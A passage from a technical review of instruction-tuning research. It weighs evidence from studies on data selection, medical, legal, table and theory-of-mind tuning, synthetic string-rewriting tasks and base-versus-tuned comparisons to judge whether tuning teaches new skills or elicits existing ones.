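The two datasets improved OLMo by nearly the same amount, about 17 and 18 points. T5 gained 28 points from Flan and 24 from the other dataset. That four-point difference is well outside the variation between seeds, which is about one point, but it is small compared with the gain from either dataset.

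Random guessing on MMLU scores 25 per cent, so both untuned models were at or near that level. After tuning they scored almost twice that, which they couldn't have done just by learning to name one of the four options, without some knowledge of the answers. Either the base models already contained that knowledge or both datasets supplied a similar amount of it. The first explanation seems more likely because the datasets present their material so differently, but both are large and cover many subjects, so the second remains possible. A narrow control dataset, like the poems that Hewitt and colleagues used, would have done more to distinguish between the two explanations.

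### Selected examples and random subsets

If tuning mostly brings out existing abilities, it may not matter much which examples a developer chooses. Many papers propose ways to choose them, but the results are often disappointing. *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) tested four such strategies with LLaMA-7B on four source datasets. One strategy used GPT-3.5 to rate the examples, and another took those with the longest responses. The third, Cherry, favored examples that were difficult for a partly trained model. The fourth, DEITA, combined a quality rating with a check that the examples weren't too similar. The study compared each selection with random subsets of the same size, between 1,000 and 10,000 examples.

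Only DEITA consistently beat the random subsets on AlpacaEval. The performance of some strategies depended heavily on subset size. With the Dolly dataset, Cherry was the best strategy at 5,000 examples and the worst at 10,000. For three of the strategies, MMLU scores at 1,000 examples were between 34.3 and 35.4 per cent across all four source datasets, even with different training settings. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) likewise found that many methods did worse than random selection when choosing large training sets from large pools.

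The comparison tests whether a selection formula can find better examples within a dataset. A random subset of Dolly isn't a control dataset, because it has the same kinds of task and the same human authors as a selected subset. A formula can fail to find better examples even if content matters a great deal, so such a failure isn't evidence that any data will do.

Diddee and Ippolito's results suggest that the choice of examples does matter. When they drew random subsets only from examples that none of the strategies had chosen, these subsets did worse than everything else in most tests. Ordinary random subsets may do well partly because they include some of the good examples by chance. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) found that random subsets with 1 to 15 per cent of Alpaca always did worse than the full dataset, while subsets chosen by its method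 did better.

The choice of benchmark also affects which strategy looks best. In Diddee and Ippolito's experiments, random subsets did worst on MMLU but were competitive on an average of seven tasks. With larger subsets, strategies that did better on AlpacaEval tended to do slightly worse on IFEval, which tests whether responses meet requirements that a program can check. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) similarly reports that DEITA did better on BBH, while IFD, the difficulty measure behind Cherry, did better on AlpacaEval. As with Flan V2 and Code-Alpaca, each choice of data helped on some benchmarks and not others, so it may not make much sense to call one subset better in general.

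Selection has a clearer purpose when the developer knows what the model will be used for, and Diddee and Ippolito recommend focusing on such cases. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) uses a sample of the target task to choose the training examples. This lowered the loss on new examples of the task more than random selection did. The advantage was small when the training pool and the target came from the same dataset, as expected, since a random subset is then already relevant.

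## Tuning for specialist fields such as medicine and law

A model tuned on medical data usually gets better at medical questions, but tuning it on general instructions might have produced much of the same gain. To find out what the domain data add, researchers have to compare the model with one tuned on general data, or on domain data with altered content.

### Correct answers that conflict with the model's own

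Ren and colleagues varied the content of the tuning data, using three sets of the same size. One corrected the model's mistakes, another repeated them, and the third contained questions the model had already got right. The questions covered medicine, history, engineering and law. All three sets included explanations of the answers and an equal amount of general instruction data.

The researchers tuned Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama-2 on each set. They tested them on held-out questions from the same dataset, on MMLU questions in the same field, and on MMLU questions in other fields. Averaging the published scores over the 16 combinations of model and field gives these percentages:

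| Tuning set | Same dataset | Same field | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the model got right | 49.1 | 56.0 | 52.1 |
| Questions it got wrong, with its own wrong answers | 43.1 | 51.2 | 48.8 |
| Questions it got wrong, with correct answers | 37.8 | 41.4 | 41.9 |

(The paper's text puts the difference between the top and bottom rows at 14.57 points for other fields, but the scores in its table give 10.24.)

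The top row is hard to compare with the others because its questions were easier for the model. The other two rows use identical questions, and the wrong answers gave better results than the correct ones in 45 of 48 comparisons. Ren and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning aligns instructions with knowledge the model already has, rather than teaching it about a field.

The way the questions were selected suggests another explanation for this result. In the set that corrects the model's mistakes, the right option is never the one the model prefers. Training can therefore lower the loss by teaching the model to avoid its first choice, whatever the subject. If a model's first choice on new questions is right 55 per cent of the time and its second choice 20 per cent, learning to skip its first choice would lower its score to 20 per cent without it forgetting any facts. An ordinary medical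 dataset wouldn't teach this habit, because it contains many questions that the model already answers correctly.

The scores outside the training field fit this explanation. Training on corrections did about as much harm in other fields as in the field the corrections came from, even though learning correct facts about engineering shouldn't make a model worse at history. Mistral-7B scored 29.4 per cent on MMLU's history questions after training on corrections to its history mistakes, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. It scored 67.7 per cent after training on history questions it had already got right.

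In a second experiment, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write the knowledge needed for each missed question and added it to the prompt. Tuning on the corrections then gave an average score of 42.8 per cent, compared with 35.6 without the added text. Ren and colleagues take this as further evidence that learning conflicting facts causes the damage. But the added text may also change which option the model prefers, in which case tuning no longer requires it to reject its first choice.

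Mixing corrections with the model's own wrong answers usually worked better than using either alone, which counts against the idea that conflicting facts are simply harmful. To explain this, Ren and colleagues propose that tuning succeeds when the model's answers stay close to those of the base model. Among 96 tuned models, those that ranked the options more like their base model tended to score higher. The correlation was about 0.8 for Mistral-7B, but about 0.2 and not significant for Llama-2-7B.

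We would expect such a correlation whenever most of the tuning does damage, because a model that has changed little can't have lost much. The Llama-2-7B results also contradict the explanation. Training the model on its own wrong answers moved its predictions further from the base model's than training it on corrections did (a KL divergence of 0.93 against 0.51, where zero means no difference), yet the version trained on wrong answers scored higher in ten of twelve tests. The experiments show that a dataset consisting only of a model's mistakes is a poor way to teach it facts, but they are much weaker evidence about ordinary medical or legal data.

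### A thousand general examples against much larger datasets

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, make a broader claim, that instruction tuning "fails to enhance knowledge or skills" in language models. They tuned models with LoRA or with full-parameter tuning, asked them open-ended questions, and had GPT-4 Turbo rate the responses from 1 to 5 for factuality, helpfulness and three other qualities. These are the factuality ratings on 800 general questions for Llama-2 models tuned on 1,000 or 326,000 examples from the Tulu-2 collection:

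| Model size | LoRA, 1,000 | LoRA, 326,000 | Full tuning, 1,000 | Full tuning, 326,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 3.48 | 3.72 | 2.13 | 3.35 |
| 13B | 3.76 | 4.05 | 2.57 | 3.33 |
| 70B | 4.25 | 4.43 | 3.12 | 3.75 |

At every model size, LoRA on 1,000 examples beat full tuning on 326,000. Ghosh and colleagues also compared the LoRA model with one fully tuned on MedInstruct, a set of 52,000 medical instructions with responses written by a language model. They report that the LoRA model, though trained on general data, did better even on 216 medical questions.

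To see what had changed, they let each tuned model write a response and checked where each token in it ranked in the base model's predictions for the same text. They counted a token as unshifted if it ranked first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower. With LoRA, the tuned model mostly wrote what the base model would have written, and a larger dataset hardly changed this. The shifts occurred mainly in the first few words of a sentence and in style words such as "However" and "typically". Full tuning shifted far more tokens, of all kinds and throughout the sentence. For both methods, the shifts were smaller in larger models.

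Ghosh and colleagues infer that LoRA models answer from what they learned in pretraining, while full tuning adds new material that makes the answers worse. Some of that material is easy to trace to the tuning data. A model fully tuned on Dolly named the Cheshire Cat when asked for the smallest breed of dog. The Cheshire Cat appears in the Dolly data in a list of famous cartoon cats. The same model credited Superman to Jim Henson, who is listed in the data as a creator of Sesame Street. Human reviewers linked 87 per cent of sampled false or unhelpful phrases from fully tuned models to a related training example, compared with 13.9 per cent for LoRA models.

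These errors are evidence that full tuning changes what a model knows, though in this case not for the better. The model learned associations from its tuning data and then applied them to the wrong questions.

The ratings don't fully support even that finding. More data improved factuality at every model size, by 0.6 to 1.2 points with full tuning and by 0.2 to 0.3 points with LoRA. Ghosh and colleagues call scaling ineffective with LoRA, but the gains, though small, are consistent. The full-tuning gains are hard to reconcile with the idea that such training mainly degrades knowledge, since 326 times as much data should then have made the model worse.

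The training settings may also have favored LoRA. LoRA and full tuning both used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$. Ren and colleagues found that Mistral-7B's loss spiked during full tuning at less than half that rate, and the developers of OLMo 2 used one-fifth of it for supervised fine-tuning. Full tuning might therefore have done better with a lower learning rate.

### Medical and general data in equal amounts

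The comparison with the medical model has a more basic problem, because the two models differed in tuning method, number of examples and subject all at once. The paper's appendix contains a fairer comparison, which its authors don't discuss. These are factuality ratings on the medical test for Llama-2-13B:

| Tuning data | Examples | LoRA | Full tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA (general) | 1,000 | 4.31 | 2.66 |
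| Dolly (general) | 15,000 | 4.19 | 2.87 |
| MedInstruct | 1,000 | 4.63 | 4.75 |
| MedInstruct | 10,000 | 4.84 | 4.29 |
| MedInstruct | 25,000 | 4.78 | 4.04 |
| MedInstruct | 52,000 | 4.74 | 4.21 |

With 1,000 examples each, medical data beat general data by 0.3 points with LoRA and by more than two points with full tuning. Full tuning on 1,000 medical examples also beat LoRA on the same examples, so LoRA wasn't always the better method. Llama-2-70B shows a similar difference, with ratings of 4.88 after LoRA tuning on 1,000 medical examples and 4.56 after 1,000 from Tulu-2. (The appendix gives the 70B models tuned on all 52,000 medical examples exactly the same ratings as the 13B ones, which looks like a copying error.)

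The models tuned on medical data clearly did better, but the medical content may not be the reason. Ghosh and colleagues found that LIMA's long responses lead fully tuned models to pad their answers with invented facts, and that shortening the training responses reduced the problem. Models tuned on LIMA could therefore do badly on any factual test. The medical test also comes from the same collection as the MedInstruct training data, so models tuned on that data may have had more training on that kind of request.

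The ratings for larger medical datasets fit this second reading. A set of 52,000 medical examples should contain far more facts than one of 1,000, but the larger set raised the LoRA rating by only 0.11 and lowered the rating for full tuning by half a point. Perhaps the first thousand examples taught the model how to answer medical questions using facts it had already learned. However, the LoRA ratings were already close to the maximum of 5, which left little room for improvement.

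The paper's limitations section restricts the findings to general-purpose data and says that tuning for a particular field might add skills and knowledge. This claim is much more modest than the one in the abstract, and the evidence supports it better.

*LLM-as-Jev* (2026), which tunes models to make decisions by choosing among candidate answers, similarly claims that tuning aligns the output format and helps a model tell candidates apart but "cannot inject world knowledge". A model with 0.6 billion parameters improved from 22.2 to 60.5 per cent on Banking77, a test of sorting bank customers' requests into many categories, which the paper attributes to better format compliance. Full tuning of a 4-billion-parameter model brought gains only in the business fields it targeted. Format alone does not easily explain those gains, because a model that gets better at telling one field's categories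 apart has probably learned something about the distinctions used in that field, even if it has learned no new facts about the world.

### How much of a legal gain comes from law

The gain from training on data from an unrelated field gives a rough estimate of how much of the gain from relevant data is generic. *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training* (2025) applies this method to embedding models, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. Training on Reddit posts improved a model's accuracy on scientific abstracts by 14.7 points. The two kinds of text have little in common, so the paper attributes most of this gain to learning to represent whole sentences. Training on abstracts from other sciences improved accuracy more, probably because their subjects are more similar.

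Niklaus, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *LawInstruct*, provide data for a similar calculation in law. They turned 58 legal datasets from 17 jurisdictions into 12 million instruction examples, then tuned Flan-T5, a version of T5 that Google had already instruction-tuned, on an equal mixture of these examples and general instructions from the Flan collection. The calculation uses scores on LegalBench, a set of 162 legal reasoning tasks.

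| Flan-T5 size | Before (%) | After legal and general tuning (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25.3 | 34.9 | 9.6 |
| Base | 29.9 | 44.9 | 15.0 |
| XL | 50.1 | 58.1 | 8.0 |
| XXL | 31.3 | 59.6 | 28.3 |

The XXL model's gain is the largest but the least convincing, because the model scored suspiciously low before tuning, almost 19 points below the smaller XL model. Niklaus and colleagues cite a score of 60.1 per cent for the same untuned model, and acknowledge that their own measurements of it differ significantly from published ones. The XXL model shows no gain from tuning if 60.1 per cent is used as the baseline.

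Format probably explains part of the gain in the smallest model too. On tasks that involve spotting the legal issue in a case, it scored 0.3 per cent before tuning and 25.0 per cent afterwards. Guessing among a few labels would score far more than 0.3 per cent, so the untuned model can't have given valid answers very often.

Niklaus and colleagues used the XL model for their control with general data alone. Further tuning on general Flan data raised its score from 48.3 to 56.0 per cent, and the mixture of general and legal data raised it to 59.1. (The starting score differs slightly from the one in the table.) General data therefore produced 7.7 of the 10.8 points, or about 71 per cent of the gain, even though Flan-T5 had already been tuned on general data.

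The remaining 3.1 points are the best estimate of what the legal data added. Both versions used the Flan collection, but legal examples made up half the sample in the mixture, so a larger amount of training data is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the researchers used only one random seed, so part of the difference could be noise.

Tuning on legal data alone lowered the score. Niklaus and colleagues suspect this is because their instructions are worded differently from Flan's. Wording also seems to matter in their other results. On tasks drawn from one collection of contracts, where the tuning instructions were worded very differently from LegalBench's, the XL model scored about ten points lower after tuning. On two other collections, where the wording was more similar, it improved. The model presumably knows as much about one set of contracts as another, so at least some of these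 changes have little to do with legal knowledge.

To test whether the models simply needed to read more law, the researchers continued pretraining them on the English part of a large corpus of legal texts before instruction tuning. This raised the smallest model's score to 39.3 per cent, but made no difference to the Base and XXL models and lowered the XL model's score from 58.1 to 55.9. If missing legal knowledge had been holding the larger models back, we would expect more legal text to help. But the researchers say that changes in the training objective and input length between the two stages may have cancelled some of the benefit.

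Medical tuning may have a similarly mixed effect. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) reports that the changes this tuning makes inside a model improve both instruction following and output on medical tasks.

### Training on tables

General instruction data leave less to explain when every model in the comparison has already been tuned on them. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Understanding Table Instruction Tuning*, started from three such models. Earlier researchers had built specialist models for reading tables, but each group had used a different base model and different data, so nobody could tell which of the two was responsible for the results. Deng and colleagues took the training data behind four of these specialist models and tuned the same starting models on each dataset. These are some of the results for Mistral-7B-Instruct:

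| Tuning data | HiTab | TabFact | InfoTabs | TAT-QA | DeepM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5 | 62.3 | 42.8 | 18.0 | 42.9 |
| TableLlama | 70.6* | 86.8* | 27.7 | 5.6 | 70.0 |
| TableLLM | 44.1 | 11.9 | 15.4 | 25.0* | 78.6 |
| TableBench | 44.1 | 36.5 | 27.5 | 25.7 | 50.0 |
| Table-GPT | 35.8 | 61.4 | 35.8 | 14.1 | 98.0* |

An asterisk means the tuning data covered that benchmark. HiTab and TAT-QA test whether a model can answer questions about tables, TabFact and InfoTabs test whether it can tell if a table supports a claim, and DeepM tests whether it can identify which columns of two tables match.

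The effects varied with the training data and the test. The TableLlama data doubled the score on HiTab, while the Table-GPT data left it almost unchanged. The TableLlama data also raised the TabFact score by more than 24 points but lowered the InfoTabs score by 15, although both test the checking of claims against tables. Deng and colleagues suspect that the model learned patterns specific to TabFact instead of the reasoning that both tests require.

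Formatting failures could also explain some of the losses. A TabFact claim is either supported or refuted, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. After tuning on the TableLLM data, the model scored 11.9 per cent, so it must have often given no valid label or systematically chosen the wrong one. Without figures for how often its answers followed the required format, it's hard to know how much its ability to check claims declined.

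There was also some transfer between quite different tasks. When Deng and colleagues tuned on the TableLlama data, the DeepM score rose from 42.9 to 70.0, even though the data contained no examples of column matching. The gain may reflect a more general skill with tables, whether newly learned or elicited. However, the DeepM score is recall, the share of the true matches that the model found. It doesn't penalize false matches, so a model can also improve its score by proposing more matches.

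The starting model also made a large difference. On WikiTQ, another set of questions about tables, models tuned on the same TableLLM data scored 26.7 per cent when they started from OLMo, 32.3 from Mistral and 37.7 from Phi-3. Untuned Mistral scored 27.9 per cent, so the choice of base model mattered more here than tuning on 80,000 examples about tables.

Deng and colleagues attribute the TableLLM data's good results on question answering to responses that include the reasoning, for instance by explaining that the answer comes from counting the entries in a column. This is only a plausible guess, because the datasets differ in many other ways. Testing it would require two datasets that differ only in the reasoning their responses include.

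### Stories that require reasoning about beliefs

Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) built datasets of this kind in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, believe or want. In a typical test, Anne puts an apple in a drawer and leaves, Beth moves it to the fridge, and the model has to say where Anne will look for it. The right answer is the drawer. If Anne had stayed in the room, it would be the fridge, and a model could get it right by tracking only the apple.

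A program called ExploreToM generates such stories and records what each character has seen, so it can work out the correct answers without a language model. It can also check whether a question's answer depends on which character it is about. A question with the same answer for every character requires only keeping track of events.

Sclar and colleagues used this to tune five copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 85,000 examples each. The share of stories with at least one question that required reasoning about beliefs was 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. When they tested the models on ToMi, an established theory-of-mind benchmark, they found that a high share of such stories was crucial for good performance. The datasets came from the same program and were the same size, so this is better evidence that content matters than any of the medical or legal comparisons.

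The set without such stories isn't quite a neutral control, however. If every character always knows where the apple is, a model can answer all the questions by reporting the apple's location, and training will reward this shortcut. Some of the difference between the five models may therefore come from the harm done by learning it, much as the corrections in Ren and colleagues' experiment may have taught a bad habit.

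A separate model, which Sclar and colleagues tuned on 79,700 questions, shows how far the benefit extended.

| Benchmark | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi (%) | 68 | 95 |
| Hi-ToM (%) | 30 | 59 |
| BigToM (%) | 75 | 81 |
| OpenToM (F1) | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| FANToM (%) | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so format is unlikely to explain gains of 27 and 29 points. The model also did well on new ExploreToM stories with more people and more events than any in its training data, which suggests that it hadn't just memorised a few plots. But the gains were largest on ToMi and Hi-ToM, whose stories consist of the same kinds of events as the training data. The model did not improve on FANToM, so it had not learned to reason about beliefs in every setting. Sclar and colleagues think length is the likely reason for the lack of improvement, because FANToM's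 texts can exceed 1,000 tokens and the training examples had at most 300.

A dataset on the right subject can easily have few examples that require the skill it is supposed to teach. When Sclar and colleagues had the program generate ToMi-style stories at random, between 91 and 95 per cent of the questions had the same answer for every character. Tuning a model on these stories would give it thousands of examples about people, rooms and hidden objects, but very few that required working out what anyone believed. If that data worked no better than unrelated data, the result would be weak evidence about whether tuning can teach theory of mind.

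## Tests on unseen tasks and altered problems

Trying a tuned model on unfamiliar tasks is the most direct test of whether tuning taught it a skill, because remembered answers and habits specific to the training tasks are of little use there. But the base model may already have had the skill, so the test has to compare the tuned model with a well-prompted base model or use a task that pretraining didn't cover.

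### Tuned models and base models with worked examples

A base model that doesn't answer a question given alone will often answer it if the prompt starts with a few solved questions of the same kind. This method, called in-context learning, doesn't change the model's weights, so any ability it reveals was there before instruction tuning.

Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, tested whether instruction-tuned models can do more than their base models. They tuned LLaMA-2 13B on 20,000 examples from 37 tasks in an early version of the Flan collection. On 21 tests, they gave the tuned model only the question and the base model the question with worked examples. The two models did well and badly on much the same tests. The rank correlation between their published scores is about 0.68, where 1 would mean that both models ranked the tests in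 the same order. Differences in how easy the tests are to guess don't fully explain this, because on the 15 tests scored by accuracy, the correlation is still 0.67 after subtracting the score for guessing.

Grouping the tests by their relation to the tuning data shows where the two models differ. The figures below are average points above guessing, calculated from the same scores.

| Test tasks | Base model with worked examples | Tuned model without examples |
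|---|---|---|
| In the tuning data (4 tasks) | 7.8 | 33.5 |
| Related to the tuning data (3 tasks) | 13.8 | 18.6 |
| Unlike the tuning data (6 tasks) | 12.6 | 9.4 |

On all six tasks in the bottom row, the base model with examples did slightly better than the tuned model. On three of them, including one on tracking objects as people swap them, neither model did much better than guessing. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that tuned models can't solve any of these tasks unless base models can solve them with examples. This favours elicitation, because if tuning had taught a general skill, it should have helped with at least some tasks that the base model couldn't do. The tuned model struggled with the same tasks, and the main benefit of tuning was that the user no longer had to supply examples.

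The correlation alone is weaker evidence. Two students' marks on each question of an exam will correlate because some questions are harder than others, even if only one student has taken the course. Adding 20 points to all of the tuned model's scores would also leave the rank correlation unchanged.

QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, is also an exception among the related tasks. With examples, the base model scored 51.3 per cent, where guessing gives 50. The tuned model scored 61.7 per cent, although its tuning data did not include QNLI. Either tuning taught it something useful for this task, or the examples were a poor way of bringing out what the base model could do.

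Bigoulaeva and colleagues also tuned a version of the model to write two examples of a task before answering, then gave those examples to the untuned model. On GSM8K, which is outside all the task groups in the tuning data, the untuned model scored 0.7 per cent without examples, 52.0 per cent with the generated ones and 58.2 per cent with examples from the real training set. The tuned model could therefore identify and illustrate an unfamiliar kind of task. But the generated examples may have helped mainly by showing what an answer should look like, since the untuned model's score of 0.7 per cent suggests that it rarely gave a usable answer without them.

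Bigoulaeva and colleagues also varied the wording of prompts for SocialIQA, a test that asks about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations. They replaced the plain labels "Question" and "Options" with six increasingly pompous versions, the last of which includes a request for "profound intellectual consideration". The tuned model's score fell from 61.1 to 52.8 per cent, and that of the base model with examples fell from 63.7 to 48.0. When the prompt was in Scottish Gaelic, both scored about 34 per cent, close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers interpret this as more evidence that the two kinds of model have the same limits. However, the mildest rewording lowered the base model's score by 11 points and did not lower the tuned model's, so tuning seems to have made the model less dependent on familiar wording.

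### Moving the tuning data closer to the test

The same paper includes an experiment that changes the tuning data one step at a time. It uses two tests of natural language inference, another name for textual entailment. One is QNLI. The other, MNLI, asks whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Bigoulaeva and colleagues tuned LLaMA-2 13B on four kinds of dataset, three times each with different random seeds. The average scores were:

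| Tuning data | QNLI (%) | MNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text-generation tasks only | 54.3 | 37.6 |
| All groups of tasks except inference | 66.3 | 51.2 |
| The same, plus the other inference task | 68.0 | 56.5 |
| The same, plus the task being tested | 74.4 | 64.8 |
| *No tuning, worked examples in the prompt* | 51.5 | 41.5 |

In the first four rows, the scores rise at every step as the tuning data gets closer to the test. A uniform shift would produce about the same score in all four, so the content of the data matters.

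The second row adds many tasks in which the model has to choose among given answers, so some of the gain over the first row may be format compliance, which the paper doesn't report. The third row is more informative about transfer because it adds a related task, but the effect is inconsistent across seeds. Adding QNLI to the tuning data raised the MNLI score by 12 points with one seed and by about 2 with the others. Adding MNLI changed the QNLI score by 0.1, −2.7 and 7.6 points. Bigoulaeva and colleagues say the overall trend is not statistically significant and attribute this to the small number of test tasks. Training on MNLI itself, by contrast, added at least 12 points with every seed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model gets better at the tasks it is trained on, but only weak evidence that training on one inference task improves performance on another.

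The last row also affects how to read the earlier comparison. A model tuned on no inference data scored ten points higher on MNLI than the base model did with worked examples of MNLI. The other tasks may have taught the model something about inference, or the base model may already have been capable of more than the examples brought out. In the second case, the base model's score with examples is not an upper limit on its ability.

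Format can easily spoil such comparisons, as it did with Mistral 7B. The tuned version tended to print every option with a tick emoji beside its choice, which the scoring program couldn't interpret. It scored 1.9 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 53.3 per cent for the version that first writes its own examples. Bigoulaeva and colleagues therefore left Mistral out of their analysis of task closeness.

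### Rewriting strings

Pretraining covers so much text that it is hard to find a task the base model has never seen. One solution is to do without pretraining. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, trained small models of the GPT-2 type from scratch on an artificial task. Each instruction is a rule of the form $x \to y$, which tells the model to find the first place where the letters $x$ appear in a string and replace them with $y$. For example:

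$$\text{iss} \to \text{art}: \qquad \text{m}\underline{\text{iss}}\text{issippi} \;\longmapsto\; \text{m}\underline{\text{art}}\text{issippi}$$

The second "iss" stays because the rule applies only once. In a harder version of the task, some rules don't apply to the input, and the model has to return the string unchanged, as with "canada". The task is simple, but a list of such rules, applied repeatedly, can carry out any computation.

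Zhang and colleagues kept the training set at a million examples and varied the number of different rules in it. A set with 100 rules had each one applied to 10,000 strings, while a set with 10,000 rules had each applied to only 100. They then tested the models on 100,000 examples with new rules. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, however many examples they had of each training rule. Models trained on 1,000 or more always did, even with only a few examples of each. The change was abrupt and came at around 400 rules.

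When the data included rules that didn't apply, models trained on only a few rules ended up returning every string unchanged. Such a model gets all the inapplicable cases right, so a single accuracy figure for both kinds of case would make it look partly competent even though it hasn't learned to replace anything.

The rules also had to differ in kind. In one experiment, the strings in the training rules all had a strict pattern, such as repeated letters (aaabbbccc), repeated groups (abcabc) or mirrored groups (abccba). Models trained on one pattern could apply new rules with the same pattern but scored zero on less regular ones. Models trained on all three patterns could also apply irregular rules, provided there were enough rules in training. The balance between rules mattered less. When a few rules took up most of the examples, performance held up with 10,000 or more rules but collapsed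 with 1,000, because the training data then included too few of the others.

These datasets have the same size and format and differ only in the variety of their content. Models trained on some of them fail completely, while models trained on others succeed, which a uniform shift in output would not explain. The models had no pretraining, so they must have learned the skill from the training examples. This shows that training on instructions and responses can teach a general procedure.

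The experiment doesn't show that ordinary instruction tuning does the same. Training a tiny model from scratch on a million examples is closer to pretraining than to briefly adjusting a model already trained on much of the internet. The new rules also differ from the training rules only in their letters, so this is a narrow kind of transfer. The difference in starting point may explain why variety was essential here but not for the models that Hewitt and colleagues tuned on poems, which could rely on pretraining.

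### Unfamiliar tasks for pretrained models

Zhang and colleagues also tested Llama-2-7B, but made the task harder because language models already learn plain replacement in pretraining. In the new version, the model replaces a word in a sentence and then encrypts the replacement by shifting each letter a given number of places along the alphabet. Told to replace "cat" with "dog" and shift by three, it should turn "The cat slept" into "The grj slept". They tuned the model with LoRA on 40,000 examples and tested it on words that weren't in the training data. When the training data contained few different instructions, the model again solved only the cases in which nothing needed replacing, but with more instructions it learned to replace and encrypt.

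In a second paper, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *ONLY-IF*, moved from letters to algebra. Each instruction is an identity such as

$$a^2 - b^2 = (a+b)\times(a-b)$$

and the model has to find the part of a long expression that fits it. Given $((2x+5)^2-(3y-6)^2)^3 + (\log 5t - \cos 4k)$, it has to recognise that $a$ is $2x+5$ and $b$ is $3y-6$, rewrite the difference of squares, and leave the rest alone. Mistral-7B found this difficult both without examples and with a few in the prompt. After tuning on 50,000 examples, it could apply identities it hadn't trained on, and did so better when those examples covered more identities.

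They also studied specialist models, which were trained to apply a chosen set of identities to simple expressions and tested on more deeply nested ones. For a fixed number of training examples, the models did best when some of the examples covered other identities, and worse when there were too few or too many of these. The examples of other identities therefore helped, even though each one took the place of an example from the chosen set.

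Using pretrained models brings the experiments closer to normal practice, but it again becomes unclear whether tuning taught a skill or drew on existing ones. Letter-shifting ciphers and the difference of two squares are common in books and on the web, and both models had very probably seen them. The tasks were new in combining encryption with replacement, or in applying an identity inside a long random expression. Mistral's poor scores with worked examples make it less likely that it could already do the algebra, but Li and Liu's definition also requires knowing whether it could sometimes succeed in many attempts. Tuning on varied rules may have taught a new procedure, or it may have made the model reliable at combining steps it already knew separately.

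### Base and tuned models with twenty attempts

Munjal and colleagues asked whether the tuned versions of well-known models are any better than the base versions. They compared 16 models, with between 0.6 billion and a trillion parameters, on GSM8K, MATH-500 and MedCalc, a set of over 1,000 clinical calculations of 55 types.

The measure was pass@20, which counts a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of solving the problem is

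$$\text{pass@}20 = 1-(1-p)^{20}$$

so a model that is right only one time in ten will solve 88 per cent of problems. The table gives the base model's score first and the tuned model's second, in per cent.

| Model | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, eight examples | MedCalc, no examples | MedCalc, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 / 84.8 | 83.3 / 85.8 | 42.7 / 30.4 | 52.1 / 57.0 |
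| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 / 67.0 | 96.2 / 97.4 | 70.1 / 60.2 | 79.1 / 76.2 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8 / 58.2 | 95.4 / 91.5 | 51.7 / 44.9 | 61.6 / 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 / 69.9 | 97.1 / 95.8 | 63.0 / 65.8 | 79.0 / 74.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 / 67.6 | 97.9 / 95.8 | 76.2 / 70.1 | 89.4 / 74.8 |

The largest gap on GSM8K was for Llama3-70B, whose tuned version scored 32.67 points below the base model when the prompt contained no worked examples. With eight examples, the gap shrank to less than four points. Munjal and colleagues infer that tuned models rely on particular prompting patterns instead of intrinsic reasoning.

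The recovery makes it unlikely that tuning had damaged the model's arithmetic. The low scores also seem to have little to do with reasoning, because in the table the tuned version of Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, scored 84.8 per cent without examples, well above the tuned version of Kimi-K2, which has a trillion parameters. Something in the set-up must have lowered the scores of the larger tuned models, possibly the output format. Munjal and colleagues required tuned models to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a strict data format. Base models could write freely, and a small language model extracted their answers.

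The 20 attempts were also generated differently for the two kinds of model. For base models, Munjal and colleagues started each attempt with a different first token to make the attempts differ. For tuned models, they sampled repeatedly at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at 0.05 the program nearly always picks the most likely one, so a tuned model's 20 attempts are almost identical. A tuned model that always solves 60 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest would score 60 per cent, while a base model with a one-in-ten chance on every problem would score 88. Munjal and colleagues leave testing both kinds of model with the same sampling method to future work.

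Varied attempts help even more when answers are easy to guess. Many clinical risk scores are small whole numbers, and 20 random picks from ten possible scores have an 88 per cent chance of including the right one. This would explain why the base version of Qwen3-0.6B beat tuned Kimi-K2 on MedCalc's diagnosis questions, by 93 per cent to 68 per cent, but scored only 5 per cent on questions that ask for a date.

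On MedCalc, unlike on GSM8K, examples didn't help the tuned models catch up with their base versions. With one worked example, the tuned Llama3-70B's disadvantage grew from 7 to 19 points, and every tuned model except Qwen3-0.6B did worse than its base version. Some of the base scores also look miscopied. SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B have identical results without examples in six of MedCalc's seven categories, and Qwen3-0.6B's results with one example match Qwen3-8B's without examples in all seven. The comparison shows that base models can produce many correct answers if they have enough varied attempts, which fits the elicitation account, but it can't show that tuning makes models worse at medical calculation.

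### Changed problems and unreliable graders

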